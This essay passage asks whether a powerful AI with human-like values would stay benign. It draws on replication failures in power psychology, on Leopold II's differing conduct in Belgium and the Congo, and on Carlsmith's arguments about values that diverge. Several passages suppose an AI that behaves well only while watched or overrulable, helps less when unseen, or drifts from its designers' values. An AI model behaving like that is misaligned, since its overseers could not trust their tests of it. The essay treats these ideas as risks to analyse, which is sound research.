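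Humans are the only example of minds that have become vastly more powerful over time. *The curious case of pretty good human inner outer alignment* asks why they stayed nice as their power grew. One answer in the discussion is that humans look much less stable when judged by what evolution selected for. For instance, many people now put preventing harm above purity. They see this as progress, but it is a drift away from the values that evolution produced. An AI's designers would be in evolution's position, and might see the AI's values as corrupted by changes that the AI considered part of growing up.

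Humans also gained their power without being able to edit their brains. Byrnes suspects that his plans, if they worked at all, would survive an AI's changes to itself, but he says he hasn't thought about this very carefully.

### Laboratory studies of power

Soares and the pessimist Byrnes describes both rely on the saying that power corrupts. Psychologists have tested a mild version of it. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked people to recall a time when they had power over someone or someone had power over them, and then to draw a capital E on their own foreheads. About a third of those who recalled having power drew it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to others, compared with 12% of the rest. In other experiments, people who felt powerful were worse at reading emotions from faces.

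The forehead result has not held up well. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports that it failed to replicate in the Many Labs 3 project, which tested nearly 3,000 people and found a difference of 0.03 standard deviations, compared with 0.77 in the original. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, found a trend in the predicted direction in only one of their samples, and their overall estimate is compatible with a modest effect in either direction. A study of power and empathic concern also failed to replicate with 265 people, according to FORRT's *Narrowing down to open up for other people's concerns*.

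*How does power affect empathy?* cites a study in which pairs of people told each other about times they had suffered. Those with a higher sense of power felt less distress and compassion. But the researchers did not give anyone power in that comparison, so being less compassionate may make people feel more powerful, rather than the reverse.

*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 14,871 people and found that making people feel powerful had no reliable overall effect on how helpful they were. The effect seemed to depend on whether others could see the behaviour. People made to feel powerful helped more in public, by 0.75 standard deviations, and perhaps less in private, by 0.37, though the private result was not statistically significant. We would expect this pattern if power weakened concern for others but left the desire for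 approval intact. If the same were true of an AI with human-like motives, power might make it less helpful when it could act unseen.

However, the private result is uncertain. For five of the 13 private effects that Zhu and colleagues list, the estimate lies outside its own confidence interval, apparently because of a sign error. If the intervals are right, the simple average of the 13 changes from −0.41 to about +0.14. Two of the ten public effects also appear to duplicate experiments the analysis had already counted.

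Results elsewhere are mixed too. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) reports this effect for helpful acts that bring the helper no status. *Lacking status hinders prosocial behavior among the powerful* describes two small studies in which people with power helped less if they lacked others' respect. An AI that people feared or resented might also have power without respect.

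The kind of power may also matter. *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* distinguishes between having influence over others and being free of theirs. In a sample of 295, people with influence over others stereotyped less than people who were only free of others' influence. A superintelligence would have both kinds of power, and none of these studies shows how they would combine. Spending a few minutes remembering being the boss is also very different from ruling a country.

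### Rulers with few checks

Leopold II of Belgium is perhaps the closest thing to a controlled comparison. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2003) point out that he ruled two countries at once under different rules. In Belgium he needed the support of ministers and a parliament, and his reign brought wider voting rights and limits on child labour. In the Congo, which he owned personally from 1885 to 1908, his agents forced people to collect rubber, took hostages and mutilated villagers. Historians think millions may have died.

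Leopold's motives may have been the same in Belgium and the Congo, with only Belgium's institutions restraining him at home. Racism and distance probably mattered too. But anyone who judged him by his conduct in Belgium would have been badly wrong about what he would do in the Congo, and testers who observe an AI only while people can still overrule it could make the same mistake.

Byrnes's optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about 30 years, as someone who stayed fairly sane and humble in power. But Lee had to win elections, so his power was not unchecked. His government also held opponents without trial, one of them for 23 years, which makes him a doubtful model of restraint.

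More systematic research suggests that a leader's character matters more when fewer people can overrule them. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) studied 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident. Economic growth changed noticeably after autocrats died, but not after democratic leaders did. This shows that individual autocrats affected growth, for better or worse, but not that power had changed them. People who fight their way to the top may have been unusually ruthless from the start.

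Even dictators depend on other people. Milan Svolik (2012) counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and found that insiders had removed about two-thirds of them. An AI that could run its own factories and police might have no insiders to fear. The history of human rulers suggests that good conduct may depend on checks, but it can't show how a decent mind would behave without any, because every ruler faced some.

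### Whether people would agree on reflection

Even a perfect copy of human values would leave a problem, because people's values differ. Many arguments about AI risk include the claim that value is fragile, meaning that an extremely powerful AI with slightly wrong values would create a nearly worthless future. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies this claim to people in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). A future that one person shaped without limits might be nearly worthless to another, unless their values would converge as they thought more, and Carlsmith doubts that we can count on this.

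Suppose Ada and Ben both care about pleasure and achievement. Ada adds them, with a weight of 0.6 on pleasure and 0.4 on achievement. Ben multiplies them, so a life that lacks either is worth nothing to him. In everyday life they usually agree. For example, both would prefer a job with 6 units of pleasure and 5 of achievement to one with 4 and 3. Now suppose one of them gets 100 units to divide between pleasure and achievement for everybody.

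| Who decides | Pleasure | Achievement | Worth to Ada | Worth to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 100 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Ben | 50 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |

Their scores are on different scales, so they can only be compared within a column. Ada's choice is worthless to Ben, but Ben's choice still gives Ada five-sixths of the best she could have had. If they had to bargain, they would probably end up close to Ben's choice, but a powerful AI with Ada's values wouldn't have to bargain.

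Nielsen (2025), in *Notes on deep atheism*, observes that experiences such as a personal tragedy can change how much someone trusts the universe, often at the level of instinct. Two people who reason equally well from different instincts could disagree more after further thought than they did before.

In a later essay, Carlsmith notes that human values also include tolerating and helping people whose values differ from one's own. An AI that inherited these values might leave Ben some freedom even though it disagreed with him. But people differ in how tolerant they are, and an AI could reason itself out of tolerance, just as Soares fears it could reason itself out of kindness. Designers who copied human values faithfully would therefore also copy people's disagreements, and would have to decide whose values the AI should start from.
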